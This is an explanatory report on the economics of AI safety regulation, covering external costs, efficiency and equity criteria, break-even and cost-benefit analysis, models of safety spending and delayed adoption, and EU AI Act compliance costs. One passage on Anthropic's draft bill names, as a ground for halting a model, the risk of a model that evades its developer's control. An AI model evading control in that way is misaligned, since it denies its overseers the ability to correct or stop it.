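# Efficient and socially desirable policy instruments in AI governance

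## What does it mean for an AI rule to be efficient, and what else is it judged by?

Policy instruments in AI governance are the tools governments use to try to reduce the harm AI may do, such as safety tests, audits, taxes and limits on who may use a model. In 2026 the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, argued in a statement from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte that oversight of the largest developers would "protect Americans from catastrophic risk". David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, warned that a rival proposal could impose costs on small developers and give the best-funded laboratories an advantage, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

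A rule can prevent far more harm than it costs and still put the cost on the wrong people or leave fewer companies in control of the industry. Congress had not settled these questions by early December 2026. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) listed federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of the most advanced models and mandatory incident reporting among the leading proposals, but found no clear consensus on what a final law would include.

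### Why developers take too much risk

The economic case for any such rule starts from external cost, which is harm that falls on people other than the decision-makers. Because the decision-makers don't bear this harm, they take too much risk. Arthur Pigou, a Cambridge economist, gave the classic account of the idea in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). One of his examples was a railway whose engines throw sparks into the woods beside the track. If the railway does not pay for the burnt trees, it runs more trains, with fewer precautions, than it would if it owned the trees.

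An AI developer is in a similar position. It collects the revenue from a new model, but if criminals use the model to hack a hospital, the hospital pays for the damage. The developer's owners also can't lose more than the company is worth, so they have no financial reason to consider harm beyond that amount.

Suppose a hypothetical safety test costs a developer $10 million and lowers the chance of a serious accident by one percentage point. The accident would cost the developer $200 million and everyone else $5 billion. The test is worth 1% of $200 million, or $2 million, to the developer, so it skips the test. To society as a whole, including the developer, the test is worth 1% of $5.2 billion, or $52 million, which is more than five times what it costs.

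Competition widens the gap, because a company that slows down for safety bears the whole loss from the delay but shares the benefit with the world. In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security (The National, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update*, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also asked Congress in an essay to stop all developers, for 60 to 90 days, from using their frontier models (those at or near the highest level of capability) to train the next generation. Only a law could impose a similar delay on his rivals. Amodei has a commercial interest in delaying them, but the same reasoning applies to any developer in his position.

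The delay is also evidence that companies supply some safety unprompted. They have reputations to protect, and courts can make them pay for some of the harm they do. People who claim that markets still supply too little safety mostly argue from incentives, without measurements. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, doubts that the risks will be addressed without "interventions that actually change the incentives that companies face" (quoted in Mother Jones, *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action*, 2026). Amodei himself warned that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

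### Cost-effective, efficient, socially desirable

Identifying a market failure is not enough to determine which rule to adopt. "Efficient" can refer to any of three standards, and a rule can meet one but fail another.

A rule is cost-effective if it achieves a given reduction in risk at the lowest total cost. If another test also lowered the chance of an accident by one point for $7 million, the $10 million test would not be cost-effective. This standard takes the target as given, so it cannot be used to judge whether one point is too little or too much.

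An efficient rule gives the largest total benefit minus cost, whoever gains or loses. This standard also determines how much precaution to take. Precautions should continue until the next one would cost more than the harm it would prevent. In the example above, a further precaution that cost $60 million and lowered the risk by one more point would fail, since it would prevent only $52 million of expected harm. The efficient amount of risk is therefore usually above zero. In the essay that Stanton describes, Amodei concedes that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero".

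Efficient rules can be strict. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human-level intelligence. Such a ban is the efficient rule if the expected harm is large enough, but even a cheap test may be inefficient when the expected harm is small.

It also matters who does the cost-benefit analysis. According to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog organisation, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation criticised a federal bill that would let AI companies do their own when deciding whether to deploy a high-risk model. The objection has a basis in the theory, because a company doing its own analysis has an incentive to count the $2 million and overlook the $50 million. The law would have to require it to count both.

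Social desirability is the broadest standard. A rule is socially desirable if it is the best option when equity, openness, plurality and legitimacy are considered along with total net benefit. Legitimacy here means that the people who live under a rule have reason to accept how it came about. The other terms are explained below.

### Could the winners pay the losers?

Measuring efficiency means adding up gains and losses across different people, and economists have long argued over what justifies this. Under the strictest test, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, a change is an improvement only if at least one person gains and nobody loses, so there is no need to weigh one person's gain against another's loss.

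Hardly any AI rule is a Pareto improvement. The safety test in the example isn't one, because it leaves the developer $8 million worse off (it pays $10 million and avoids $2 million of expected loss), even though everyone else gains $50 million. Maximilian Kasy, an economist at Oxford, writes in *The Political Economy of AI* (2024) that the actions and policies AI systems choose "(almost) always generate winners and losers", and a judgement about AI or its regulation has to weigh some people's gains against other people's losses. A government that adopted only Pareto improvements would leave nearly everything as it is, including the external costs.

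Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a looser criterion in two 1939 articles. A change meets it if the winners could compensate the losers in full and still come out ahead. In the example, the public could pay the developer $8 million to cover its loss and keep $42 million, so the mandatory test meets the criterion. Kaldor's example was the repeal of the British Corn Laws, which were tariffs on imported grain. Repeal made bread cheaper and landlords poorer. Kaldor argued that economists could show that the gain exceeded the loss, but that whether the landlords should be compensated was a political question.

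A rule passes the Kaldor-Hicks test if the winners could compensate the losers, even if they never do. Whether governments can arrange such payments in practice is a separate matter. Without compensation, a rule can pass while making poor people poorer, provided that richer people gain more than the poor lose. The test also measures losses in money, and a household with little income can offer little to avoid a harm, so its losses tend to be counted at a low figure. This report calls a rule efficient if it does best by this test, so the term carries the same faults.

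### The instruments

The rules under discussion differ first in whom they cover. Some use a compute threshold, which applies legal duties above a set amount of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that a draft bill Anthropic circulated in Congress treats models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier models, the threshold Sacks attacked. Rules can also depend on a developer's finances. The framework behind Anthropic's draft covers developers of very large models only if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion, according to the law firm Baker Botts' summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

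Other instruments govern what a developer does before releasing a model to the public. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, and here mainly means a test for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with a biological weapon. In an independent audit, an outside body checks whether a developer is complying with the law or its own safety framework. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, requiring such audits was the main distinguishing feature of SB 315, a bill the Illinois legislature passed in 2026.

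Access restrictions limit who may obtain a model or use some of its capabilities, and at the extreme they keep it off the market. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Anthropic's draft would let the Department of Commerce ask a federal judge to halt a model, but only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. Mother Jones objects that this power would not cover AI-powered fraud. The draft would therefore leave a good deal of external cost for other instruments to address.

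A tax charges developers for an activity that creates risk. Tradable permits cap the total amount of the activity and let developers trade rights to shares of that total. Liability makes developers compensate victims after harm has happened. *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, points out that the threat of paying compensation also gives companies a reason to take care beforehand. The primer adds that prevention is more valuable when harm is fast or irreversible, but that it requires lawmakers to predict harms and risks restricting harmless activity. Responding after harm occurs allows the law to improve with experience, but only after someone has been harmed.

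### Equity, openness and plurality

An instrument can do well on total cost and badly on one of three other counts.

Equity is a fair division of benefits and costs among people, rich and poor, at home and abroad. A rule can be efficient and still inequitable. A liability regime, for example, relies on lawsuits and so spares the government the expense of inspecting every model in advance, but *Mapping AI Policy* warns that it may systematically undercompensate people who cannot afford a lawyer and groups whose members each lose too little to justify a lawsuit. Preventive rules also raise equity problems, since developers typically pass the cost of compliance on to consumers.

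Openness is the freedom to obtain, study, change and share AI models. The usual test case is the open-weight model, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download, run and modify. The developer cannot take the model back once someone has downloaded it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has warned that "bad actors can potentially repurpose it for harmful ends". The cheapest way to prevent that misuse may be to forbid the release, but this would also deny the model to every researcher and small company that would have used it well.

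An op-ed by the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) cites Hassabis's warning and rejects it. The firm, which invests in start-ups, argues that the true purpose of AI regulation is to suppress open-source innovation and deter start-ups. This claim about motives is hard to check, but regulation could have these effects whatever its purpose. Academics and hobbyists have no compliance department, so a burdensome requirement may stop them where it would only inconvenience a large company.

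Plurality is the existence of many independent developers and centres of power, so that none dominates. It can conflict with efficiency because part of the cost of obeying a rule is the same whatever the firm's size (the fixed compliance cost), and because five companies are easier to supervise than five hundred. The same conflict arises within government. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want to replace differing state laws with one national standard, which is surely cheaper to obey than fifty. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws, and among federal agencies only Commerce could seek a suspension. Mother Jones criticises this for concentrating regulatory power in a single, comparatively friendly agency.

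These values can conflict with each other as well as with efficiency. *Mapping AI Policy* gives the example of open-weight models, which spread power among more developers but make it harder to restrain malicious users and enforce the law. A legislator who favours plurality may therefore have to accept more risk, or spend more to keep the risk from rising.

### Is a burden on a start-up unfair?

The dispute over small developers often confuses equity with plurality. Equity depends on which people bear a rule's cost, so the relatively heavier burden on smaller firms that Sacks describes is not necessarily an injustice to the weak. When a rule costs a start-up $2 million, some mixture of its investors, founders, employees and customers pays, and the investors may be wealthy funds and the employees well-paid engineers. The equity complaint would be much stronger if the same $2 million were added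 to the price of a service that low-income families use, even if the company raising the price were the largest in the industry.

Equity concerns people, so judging it requires tracing a rule's costs to the people who bear them. The case for small firms usually rests on other grounds, namely competition and plurality. On competition, EconoTimes reports that Sacks has argued that specialised models put pressure on the big closed providers through lower prices and quicker responses. If a rule removes that pressure, customers lose, including poor ones, so higher prices can make it an equity concern too. On plurality, a person may reasonably not want three companies to control a technology this important, even if they charge low prices and treat their customers well. That is a good reason to worry about burdens on start-ups, but it applies regardless of how wealthy their founders are.

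### Counting a dollar by who pays it

Economists can bring equity into the sum itself with a distributional weight, a factor that counts a dollar for more when it goes to or comes from a poorer person. A common formula is

w = (income / median income)^(−e)

where *e* expresses how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. At *e* = 0 every dollar counts the same. At *e* = 1 a dollar matters half as much to someone with twice the income. The US Office of Management and Budget put *e* at 1.4 in its 2023 guidance on regulatory analysis, which the Trump administration withdrew in 2025.

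Two hypothetical rules improve safety by the same amount. Rule A costs $100 million, and people at half the median income pay it, perhaps through higher prices for everyday services. Rule B costs $150 million, and people at twice the median income pay it, perhaps as shareholders.

| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $100 million | $150 million |
| Income of those who pay | half the median | twice the median |
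| Weight at *e* = 1.4 | 0.5^(−1.4) ≈ 2.64 | 2^(−1.4) ≈ 0.38 |
| Weighted cost | about $264 million | about $57 million |

Rule A is more cost-effective by $50 million without weights, but rule B is better by a wide margin once the costs are weighted. The two weighted costs are equal when *e* is about 0.29, and rule B is better at any higher value, so the reversal does not require a value as high as 1.4. The example leaves the benefits unweighted because both rules protect the same people equally. If the safety went mainly to rich or mainly to poor people, the benefits would need weights too.

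Choosing *e* involves a moral judgement, and a critic may object that this brings politics into a technical exercise. But leaving the weights out is also a moral judgement, because it amounts to setting *e* at zero. Kasy asks for the aggregation to be explicit for this sort of reason. Either choice trades off someone's gains and losses, and people can only argue about a trade-off that they can see. A critic could also accept the aim but prefer to adopt rule A and have the better-off compensate those who pay for it, which would be cheaper for everyone if the compensation were actually paid.

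A different objection is that some values, such as political equality, cannot be measured in money, however the money is weighted. If a rule lets two companies write the standards that govern everyone else, citizens lose some of their say, and how much that matters does not depend on their income. Similarly, a researcher's freedom to publish a model or a finding is no less important because someone would pay a large sum to suppress it. On this view, giving such things a dollar value already treats them as goods for sale.

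An economist would reply that a legislature makes this trade-off whether or not it says so, because every rule gives up some safety, money or freedom for something else and so implies a rate of exchange. The legislature can avoid pricing the freedom directly by treating it as a constraint, for example that open publication stays lawful, and then looking for the cheapest rule that meets it. If that rule costs $30 million more than the cheapest rule without the constraint, the freedom costs $30 million in this case.

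This answers much of the objection, because nobody has to put a value on the freedom. It does not settle how large the figure must be before the constraint should be overridden. Someone who would protect open publication when the figure is $30 million might not do so if it risked an epidemic, and the formula for *w* does not help locate the threshold between those cases. Kasy's own remedy is binding collective decisions, made after public debate, about what AI systems should aim for and who controls them.

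## How can anyone work out whether an AI safety rule is worth its cost?

The $10 million safety test was easy to judge because the example supplied every number, including the one-point fall in the chance of an accident. A regulator has to estimate those numbers. US agencies have had to do so since 1981, when President Reagan ordered them to regulate only if the potential benefits to society outweighed the potential costs. President Clinton's 1993 order, which still governs federal rulemaking, also covers costs and benefits that are hard to quantify, according to *EPA’s new way of evaluating pollution rules hands deregulators a sledgehammer* (McCabe, 2026). McCabe wrote air-pollution rules at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) under President Obama.

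### The steps of the calculation

Suppose a rule requires developers to test whether their models can help with biological weapons and to fix any problems they find, at a one-off cost of $700 million.

The analyst first forecasts what would happen without the rule. Only differences from this baseline count. Anthropic postponed its training run without any law, so the analysis of a rule requiring the same delay would include neither the safety gained from Anthropic's delay nor Anthropic's expense.

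The next step is to estimate the harm avoided and its probability. Suppose that without the rule there is a 2% chance of an AI-assisted epidemic that would kill 20,000 Americans, and that the rule lowers the chance to 1.5%. The rule then avoids 100 deaths on average (0.5% of 20,000). This calculation needs two estimates, one of how likely the epidemic is without the rule and one of how much of that likelihood the rule removes. Public debate concentrates on the first, but an error in the second distorts the result just as much.

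To compare deaths with dollars, agencies use the value of a statistical life. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. Economists infer such amounts from people's choices, such as the extra pay that workers accept for dangerous jobs. The figure measures the value of small changes in risk, not the worth of any particular person's life. US agencies routinely use $10 million or more, according to the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*. At $10 million per death, avoiding the 100 deaths is worth $1 billion, and the rule's benefits exceed its costs by $300 million.

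Discounting reduces the value of benefits that arrive later. If the epidemic threat is ten years away, the $1 billion is worth about $820 million today at a discount rate of 2% a year and about $508 million at 7%, so the rule passes only at the lower rate. The 2003 version of Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance on regulatory analysis, used 3% and 7%, according to American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record*. A 2023 revision set a default of 2%, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

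The British government discounts future benefits at 3.5% a year. This rate is the sum of 1.5% for people's preference for having things sooner and 2% for economic growth, since an extra pound matters less to people who will be richer (Cordes 2026, *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*). If AI raised growth to 5%, the same formula would give 6.5%. An analyst who expects AI to make people much richer must therefore discount future benefits more heavily, but richer people also pay more for safety, which partly offsets this.

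The costs of an AI safety rule include staff, testing and any delay to useful products. McCabe writes that the EPA gets its cost predictions from the industry it regulates and lets outside experts dispute them. An AI regulator would also depend on predictions from developers, who have a reason to overestimate.

The last step is sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation with different inputs to see which ones change the answer. Without discounting, this rule breaks even if it lowers the chance of an epidemic by 0.35 percentage points. If the true reduction is 0.3 percentage points, the rule loses $100 million.

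### Working backwards from the cost

Nobody can put the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic at 2% with any confidence. Break-even analysis avoids the problem by running the calculation backwards. The analyst starts from the cost and works out how much the rule would have to reduce risk to justify it:

required fall in each person's yearly risk of death = yearly cost / (population × value of a statistical life)

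For a rule that costs $1 billion a year in a country of 340 million people, at $10 million per statistical life, this is

$1 billion / (340 million × $10 million) ≈ 0.0000003

or about 3 in 10 million. Put another way, the rule has to prevent an average of 100 deaths a year. How demanding that is depends on the size of the disaster.

| Americans killed if the disaster happens | Fall in its yearly probability that justifies $1 billion a year |
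|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 340 million (everyone) | 1 in 3.4 million |

A rule that costs $1 billion a year and is aimed only at accidents that kill a thousand people would have to prevent one every ten years to be worth its cost, which is hard to do. If the disaster would kill everyone, almost any rule that works at all is worth its cost. Jones starts from a 1% risk of extinction over a decade, or about 1 in 1,000 a year. The $1 billion rule is worth having if it removes one part in 3,400 of that risk, and even a rule costing $100 billion a year would only have to remove about 3% of it. A sceptic who thinks the risk is a hundred times smaller should still accept the $1 billion rule if it removes about 3% of that smaller risk.

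A break-even calculation is a good answer to the objection that a rule can't be justified until the probability is known. It is a poor guide to which rule to adopt, because licensing, audits, security standards and a tax could all pass, including versions that waste most of the money. It also assumes that the rule works. If a rule requires a billion dollars of paperwork and prevents no harm, it isn't worth its cost however highly we value lives, but we couldn't tell that from the break-even figure.

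### Ranking rules by what they buy

Choosing between rules requires a comparison of what each one costs per unit of risk it removes. Two hypothetical rules show the difference.

| | Rule C | Rule D |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $1 billion | $3 billion |
| Fall in each person's yearly risk | 10 in 10 million | 12 in 10 million |
| Deaths avoided per year | 340 | 408 |
| Value at $10 million each | $3.4 billion | $4.1 billion |
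| Cost per death avoided | $2.9 million | $7.4 million |

Both rules pass the break-even test, but D costs $2 billion more than C and prevents only 68 more deaths. That is about $29 million per additional death prevented, nearly three times the value used in the calculation. A government with $3 billion to spend should adopt C and look for a better use for the remaining $2 billion.

Analysts can rank two rules by cost per unit of risk removed even when they don't know the probability of harm. If rule C removes 10% of a risk, and rule D removes 12% of the same risk at three times the total cost, D costs 2.5 times as much per unit of risk removed, whether the risk is large or tiny. Analysts still have to estimate how well each rule works relative to the other, and testing can help with that.

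*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Li Gan, 2026) models two ways a developer can find extra computing power for safety research: taking it from customers, or from capability research, the work that makes models stronger. Gan ranks the two by how much danger each removes per unit of service that customers lose. In his baseline, taking it from customers is better by this measure if they would receive more than 63.5% of the developer's computing power once capability research is finished. Below that share, capability research should contribute too. The threshold is the same whether the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75% or 25%, but the benefit is not. Safety work using customers' computing power lowers the chance from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%. Gan presents these as scenario results based on risk judgements, not as forecasts.

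### How much should a country spend?

A ranking leaves open how much risk reduction to buy in total, which is the question Jones tackles. In his model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk of extinction from AI. The risk strikes once, at the end of a period of about ten years, and spending during the period lowers it. People should keep spending until another dollar of consumption is worth as much to them as the extra chance of survival that the dollar would buy. Jones rearranges this condition into

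s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

where *s* is the share of income to spend. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption: $10 million is about 180 times the $56,000 that an average American consumed in 2023. With figures that Jones considers low, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%, so spending a little under 2% of GDP could be justified.

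For the full calculation, he assumes that at most half of the 1% risk can be eliminated, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of that reducible part. The baseline counts only people alive today. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one input at a time gives a wide range of results.

| Change to the baseline | Best yearly spending (% of GDP) |
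|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2 |
| Only 20% of the risk can be eliminated | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the part that can be eliminated | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of that part | 12.5 |
| A statistical life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 |

When spending is more effective, the best total to spend can be lower, as in the 80% case, because a smaller amount removes most of the danger.

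Jones then drew the uncertain inputs at random 10 million times, with the risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. It was zero in 33% of the runs, mostly those in which the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. In the baseline case, either lowering the risk to 0.1% or making spending one-fifth as effective would bring the best level to zero.

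The 8.1% is an average of the best answers in many possible worlds. A government has to pick one figure before it knows which world it is in, and the best single figure need not equal that average. The more robust finding is that large sums are often justified, because each life is valued at $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, more than a year's GDP per person. Jones also points to Covid-19, which had a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in lost activity to fight it, though he doubts that this amount was optimal.

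Effectiveness is the input with the least evidence. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers on the size of the risk, but he has no comparable source on how much each dollar spent reduces that risk, so he tries values from useless to almost perfect. His estimates also don't cover what the money should be spent on. One per cent of US GDP is roughly $290 billion a year, and hardly any proposed AI rule would cost close to that.

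### Waiting for evidence

Jones assumes that developers will build the technology and asks how much to spend on safety. A government can also delay the technology's use until people know more.

Suppose a new model is worth $100 billion if it is safe, but there is a 10% chance that releasing it causes $500 billion of irreversible harm. Releasing it now has an expected value of 90% of $100 billion minus 10% of $500 billion, or $40 billion, so the release passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. Now suppose a year of study would reveal whether the model is harmful, but the delay would reduce the value of a safe model to $90 billion. The developer would then release the model only if it turned out to be safe, so waiting has an expected value of 90% of $90 billion, or $81 billion. This is $41 billion more than the expected value of releasing it now.

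The answer reverses if one of the conditions changes. If the developer could withdraw the model after only $20 billion of harm, immediate release would be worth $88 billion and waiting would be a mistake. If the year of study produced no new evidence, the developer would face the same risk a year later with less to gain, and the expected value would be $31 billion. Delay is valuable when evidence will arrive, the harm is hard to reverse, and the lost year costs comparatively little.

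*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models the costs and benefits of restricting a new technology across a whole economy. In the model, each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, in which case some of the sectors that adopted it can't switch back. Every year without a disaster makes people more confident that there will never be one, so the best policy allows adoption first in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, then in the others as confidence grows.

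In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the initial probability of disaster is 20%, a disaster would take 20 years on average to appear, and half the sectors that adopt the new technology cannot switch back to the old one. By Bayes' rule, the probability falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster. At the best rate of adoption, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster. Faster growth justifies slower adoption here because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when misused, and because rapid growth makes a short delay less important to the total benefit. This result holds when damage from a disaster exceeds the technology's output. In sectors where the damage is smaller, faster growth justifies faster adoption.

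In the model, unregulated companies adopt the technology too quickly because they don't bear all the harm it causes, and the wrong sectors may adopt it first. For instance, a social media platform might be an early adopter because it profits from AI-generated disinformation, even though that disinformation harms democracy. Temporarily barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors can lead to better outcomes in the model than leaving companies unregulated.

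The 40 to 60 years are an illustration, and they depend heavily on the assumption that society learns at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. If people learn about the dangers mainly by using AI, they learn little by waiting. The economist Joshua Gans has studied that case, and Gan summarises his finding as generally favouring faster adoption. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* therefore recommends small-scale experiments over a pause, so that people discover harms while they can still limit the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early adoption in a few sectors might be worthwhile as an experiment, and that faster adoption can be best if regulation prevents misuse.

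Slowing AI development can add to risk as well as reduce output. Gan distinguishes the danger of moving to a more capable model from the danger that accumulates each month such models are in use. Slowing down leaves the first unchanged and adds to the second, unless the extra time produces useful safety research. Jones cites work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell suggesting that it may even be best to speed up, to get through a dangerous period sooner and reach the wealth that pays for protection. Whether delay helps depends on where safety knowledge comes from. It helps if that knowledge comes from dedicated research or the passage of time, but if the knowledge comes from using more advanced systems, delay postpones it too.

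### Objections to the numbers

Critics can fairly say that the probabilities are invented. Jones's survey found median estimates of existential risk of 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and these are opinions about an event that has never happened. Acemoglu and Lensman got their 20% by doubling a survey median of about 10%, to allow for lesser disasters. But a regulator who refuses to name a probability and does nothing is still acting as if it were close to zero. Nobody can say what the risk is, but break-even analysis at least lets people argue about whether a particular rule could remove one part in 3,400 of it. The criticism has more force against claims that a particular rule works, because the required reduction is so small that people may be tempted to accept those claims without scrutiny.

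Another objection is that economists derive the $10 million figure from people's decisions about small risks, so multiplying it up to the death of an entire population looks like a misuse. People can't pay $10 million to avoid certain death unless they have $10 million. There is a fairly good reply for the break-even example, because the rule changes each person's risk by only 3 in 10 million, and a person's own chance of survival is worth the same to them however many others are at risk. The objection applies more strongly to Jones's larger sums. He allows for the limit on what people can pay by making each further dollar of lost consumption hurt more. A rough version of his baseline calculation without that correction puts the recommended spending at 40% of GDP, compared with 15.8% in the full version. Neither reply accounts for what would be lost if humanity ended, beyond the deaths of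 the people now living.

That loss is part of a third complaint, that the calculations leave out foreigners and future people. The break-even example counts 340 million Americans, although an epidemic would not stop at the border. Counting 8 billion people at the same value would lower the break-even threshold from 3 in 10 million to about 1 in 80 million. Adding one future generation the size of the present one nearly doubles Jones's baseline spending. If a rule is already worth its cost when only American lives are counted, including everyone else usually strengthens the case for it. The omission matters more when setting the total budget and when judging rules that move a danger abroad or keep useful AI from poorer countries.

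Delayed benefits from AI are the hardest cost to dismiss. If AI adds 1% to US GDP, a rule that delays that gain by one month each year costs about $24 billion on top of its $1 billion in compliance costs. This raises the break-even point 25-fold, from 3 in 10 million to about 7 in a million, which is still far below Jones's 1 in 1,000. Including delay also changes the ranking of rules, because a rule with low compliance costs can be worse than an expensive one if it slows all AI progress and the expensive one causes no delay.

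A rule that slows AI down can also delay treatments that save lives. If it delays by a year a medicine that would have saved 200 people in that time, it has to prevent 200 other deaths to make up for the delay. Jones found in an earlier paper that relatively large risks from AI can be worth accepting if AI lowers death rates. His estimates of safety spending don't include deaths caused by delay, because the spending in his model doesn't slow AI down. The estimates therefore support safety research more directly than they support a pause.

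### Whose costs count in US practice

Under the 2003 version of Circular A-4, agencies count a dollar the same whoever gains or loses it. They focus on US citizens and residents and report any effects abroad separately. The 2023 revision encouraged agencies to consider income-based weights like those described earlier and to take a global perspective.

The revised Circular A-4 applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from 1 January 2025, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023). The Trump administration rescinded it later that month and returned to the 2003 text.

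Cordes, who reviewed the draft for the budget office, regrets the return to the older text but still opposes the weights. He argues that a single weighted total confuses whether a rule is efficient with whether its effects are fair, and that economists have little evidence on how much more a dollar matters to one person than to another. He would have agencies publish the unweighted result, show who gains and who loses, and leave the weighing to elected decision-makers. Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* supports weights, describing them as feasible for many agencies and as a way to overcome bias against people on low incomes. Cordes's proposal lets readers apply whatever weights they like, but it works only if agencies trace costs to the people who bear them, and he concedes that many would need new skills and data to do so.

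Since then, practice has moved further from counting all benefits. In January 2026 the EPA said it would stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of rules on smog-forming pollutants and fine particles. The agency argued that its dollar figures had conveyed more certainty than was warranted, according to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026). McCabe objects that decision-makers now have no clear way to compare the costs with the health benefits. If an administration finds decades of research on air pollution's health effects too uncertain to value in dollars, it could easily say the same of AI catastrophes.

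### Could the analysis block a frontier AI rule?

Congress and state legislatures can pass an AI law without a cost-benefit analysis. Federal agencies have to do one, which would matter if Congress left the details of an AI law to an agency. The agency would send a major rule to the budget office's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews regulations and can ask for changes or send them back.

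A rule against catastrophic risk should pass cost-benefit review on the arithmetic alone, because the break-even threshold is so low and the 1993 order allows for benefits that are hard to quantify. A hostile White House could still block it by treating the benefits as speculative and the delay to AI as a certain cost. A January 2025 executive order made new rules harder to issue by telling agencies to identify ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they propose a new one, whatever its benefits. The analysis is therefore more likely to help an unwilling administration justify rejecting a rule than to stop a willing one from adopting it.

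Opponents can also challenge a rule in court, where judges can strike it down as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency fails to justify it. In *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011), a federal appeals court threw out a rule on the election of company directors because the Securities and Exchange Commission had not properly assessed its economic effects. An AI agency would be vulnerable to a similar challenge if it required expensive tests without evidence that they detect dangerous capabilities.

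Congress could word an AI law to reduce that exposure. According to Mondaq, the Clean Air Act directs the EPA to set pollution rules without weighing industry's costs against the dollar value of better health, so the EPA's change of method in 2026 did not alter what the statute requires. An AI law with similar wording would give companies fewer grounds to sue over the cost-benefit analysis, but it would remove a check on rules whose costs far exceed their benefits.

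## What do AI rules cost to comply with, and who ends up paying?

Published estimates of what AI rules cost range from about €6,000 for a single product to trillions of dollars for a single Californian bill. Nearly all of them come from the same formula:

total cost = firms or products covered × (hours of work beyond the baseline × hourly wage + outside purchases)

Most disagreements about the total are disagreements about one of these inputs.

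### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts most of its duties on high-risk systems, such as software that assesses students. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, written for the European Commission as it prepared the law, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) estimated the cost of compliance. They listed the tasks each duty involves, took the time per task from standard German government tables, and checked the results with industry. For an average system that costs €170,000 to develop, the five main duties came to €29,277, or 17% of the development cost. The estimate fell by about 36% after they subtracted the cost of what firms would do anyway and allowed for firms becoming more efficient with practice.

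A firm without a quality management system (documented procedures for checking its products) pays much more. Renda and colleagues estimate that setting one up costs €193,000 to €330,000, and maintaining it costs €71,400 a year.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation, used the study to claim that the law would cost Europe more than €30 billion by 2025. CEPS, the research institute that led the study, rejected this claim in *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021). The Center had applied the 17% figure to all AI spending, although the study assumed that only about 10% of systems would be high-risk and that firms already did some of the work. The study's estimate for the global industry, assuming 10% coverage, was €1.6 billion to €3.3 billion in 2025. CEPS was defending its own work, but the draft law supports its point about coverage.

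The dispute over whether to count quality management systems as a compliance cost is harder to settle. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff said that counting them would be "misleading" because most companies making AI systems already had one. That is more plausible for a medical-device manufacturer than for a five-person start-up.

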